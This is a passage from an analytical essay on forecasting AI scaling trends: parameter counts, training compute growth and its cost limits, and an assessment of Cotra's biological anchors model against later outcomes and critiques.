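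The parameter trend predicts 2,500 trillion parameters for mid-2026. Kimi K3, which isn't even a dense model, has 2.8 trillion. The forecast was almost 900 times too high, yet the error is only 1.2 standard deviations. Since an error that large is ordinary for this trend, its forecast range is too wide to be useful for planning.

The table still understates the uncertainty for parameters, because four changes are too few to estimate K well. Farmer and Lafond's correction multiplies the expected squared error by (n − 1)/(n − 3), where n is the number of changes used to estimate K. This factor is 3 for the parameter record and 1.25 for the transistor record, which has eleven changes. The high K for parameters is less surprising, because faster-improving technologies were also noisier in Farmer and Lafond's data, with K on average about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement.

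### When developers change their aim

The formula covers random shocks around a constant drift. If developers start aiming for something else, the drift changes, and forecasters can't estimate the new one from older data.

When developers moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's in 2022, they began aiming for slower growth in model size. More data from before 2022 would only have narrowed a forecast's error range around the wrong growth rate. Developers later changed their targets again because of the cost of serving models.

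Clock speed was more exposed to this problem than transistor counts were, because designers stopped pursuing higher speeds once power became the limit, while customers kept wanting more transistors on a chip. A forecaster using the formula therefore also has to ask whether the people building the product still have a reason to increase the quantity being forecast.

### The 3.4-month doubling

Training compute should be less sensitive to such changes than parameter counts, because it is the total that developers divide between parameters and data. In 2018, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. From 1959 to 2012, the doubling time had been about two years. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go.

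OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit this eventually, but warned against being confident that the trend would end soon. At the time, the largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, July 2018) was already examining how long such growth could last.

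Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated what continuing the trend would cost. They used Google's advertised price for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop-day, and generously assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. A training run on the trend line would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson (about $13 billion) by May 2023, and as much as annual US GDP by June 2026.

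Even if computing prices halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because the trend has compute doubling seven times in that period. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already done so. It had probably already broken by the day OpenAI released GPT-3, when the trend line was at 20,000 petaflop-days and GPT-3 had used about 3,600.

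The forecast was right about the trend but overestimated how sharply progress would shift away from compute. The prediction was that progress would come increasingly from better algorithms and specialised applications, but compute kept growing quickly at a rate companies could afford.

### Later estimates of compute growth

In 2024 Epoch AI re-examined the record with three times as much data as before and found that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For the ten largest models at any time, the rate was 5.3-fold over the whole period but about 4.2-fold after 2018. Epoch AI left two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of the second figure. Most of their compute went into simulating games, and including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase ended with one of those two systems.

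The slowdown may have happened because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

This table starts from GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 and uses different growth rates to forecast the training compute of two later models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5 × 10^26.

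| Growth rate | Basis | GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 14 times too high | 160 times too high |
| 6.9-fold a year | Largest models, 2010–2020 | 3.3 times too high | 12 times too high |
| 3.2-fold a year | Notable models, 2010–2020 | 2.6 times too low | 4.3 times too low |
| 5-fold a year | Largest language models since 2020 | 1.3 times too high | 2.3 times too high |

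The rate in the last row comes partly from the models it predicts, so that row is not a fair hindcast. The two middle rows use only data available in mid-2020, and the choice between them changes the forecast for Grok 4 by a factor of about 50. Starting the first forecast from OpenAI's own line instead of from GPT-3 makes it about 900 times too high for Grok 4. Measured in time, that error is less than three years, since the line reached Grok 4's compute in autumn 2022.

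By the newest measurement, the computing used to train the largest language models is still growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months since 2020. Training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, and most of the remaining increase came from chips that do more computing per dollar. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold a year, so forecasts based on its two ends differ by a factor of five after four years. The estimate is also less informative about 2026 than its date suggests, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025.

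Lohn and Musser's argument also applies to this slower trend, but at a later date. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that these have lengthened by about 40 percent a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, a limit the largest models would reach around 2027.

Spending is the larger constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI increased its total computing power about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. If the leading developers eventually use most of those chips, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling the industry's investment every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year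 since 2024. Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about six months, but needs two to three years to build a data centre and power supply costing $10 billion to $30 billion.

### The biological anchors forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors. Part 1* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used these trends to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The median estimate was 2052.

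Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would have needed in 2020, using six comparisons with biology. Some were based on the computation in a human brain, others on learning over a lifetime or on evolution. The resulting range covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra then forecast how cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms would bring the requirement within reach.

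Cotra's inputs for hardware and spending can be checked against outcomes. She expected that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest training run would cost $1 billion, which together imply a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Input | Cotra's value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10^17 FLOP | about 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Growth in computing per dollar | 32% a year | 49% a year since 2023 |
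| Largest training run, 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3-fold a year | about 3-fold a year |

The outcome in the first row assumes a chip that can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40 percent of that speed and costs $3 an hour. At that price Grok 4's training would have cost about $1 billion, although a company that owns its chips may pay less. If spending doubles about every two years after 2025, as Cotra assumed, the largest run of 2026 should use about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's estimate for 2026 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 1.7 times as much.

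These predictions were hard to make. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with forecasts from a tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. At the price above, Google's Gemini Ultra would already have cost about $100 million in 2023.

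Cotra's estimate of model size is much harder to score. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 operations per second of thinking, ten times the central estimate for the human brain. Kimi K3 uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 1.7 × 10^13 per second at 80 tokens a second, which is about 600 times less than Cotra assumed. But nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought, and people can't test the assumption until they agree that transformative AI has arrived.

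In the 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

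With all the inputs combined, Cotra's figures imply that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 reassessment using Epoch AI's data put it at 10.7-fold. Suppose that the requirement was twelve orders of magnitude above the effective compute of 2020. At constant rates, reaching it takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Changing only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3 to 3, cuts the 22 years to 13. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 because the model has spending growth slow down as it approaches a fixed share of the economy.)

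Cotra brought the median forward to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the date from 2053 to 2043, and the 2025 reassessment of his version gave 2030. These later dates rely on the same framework, so they are not independent evidence for it.

Critics disagreed about which part of the model was weakest. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast had little support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that this has not happened, and that nostalgebraist's point about the algorithmic forecast turned out to matter most.

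Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for giving the compute requirement a very wide range but treating the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single values. The error formula supports this criticism, because using single values amounts to leaving out the τ²/m term, which grows fastest with the length of the forecast. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those now at the centre of the debate. Had it allowed algorithmic progress to be anywhere from 1.3- to 3-fold a year, that range alone would have spread the time needed to cover the twelve orders of magnitude from 13 to 22 years.
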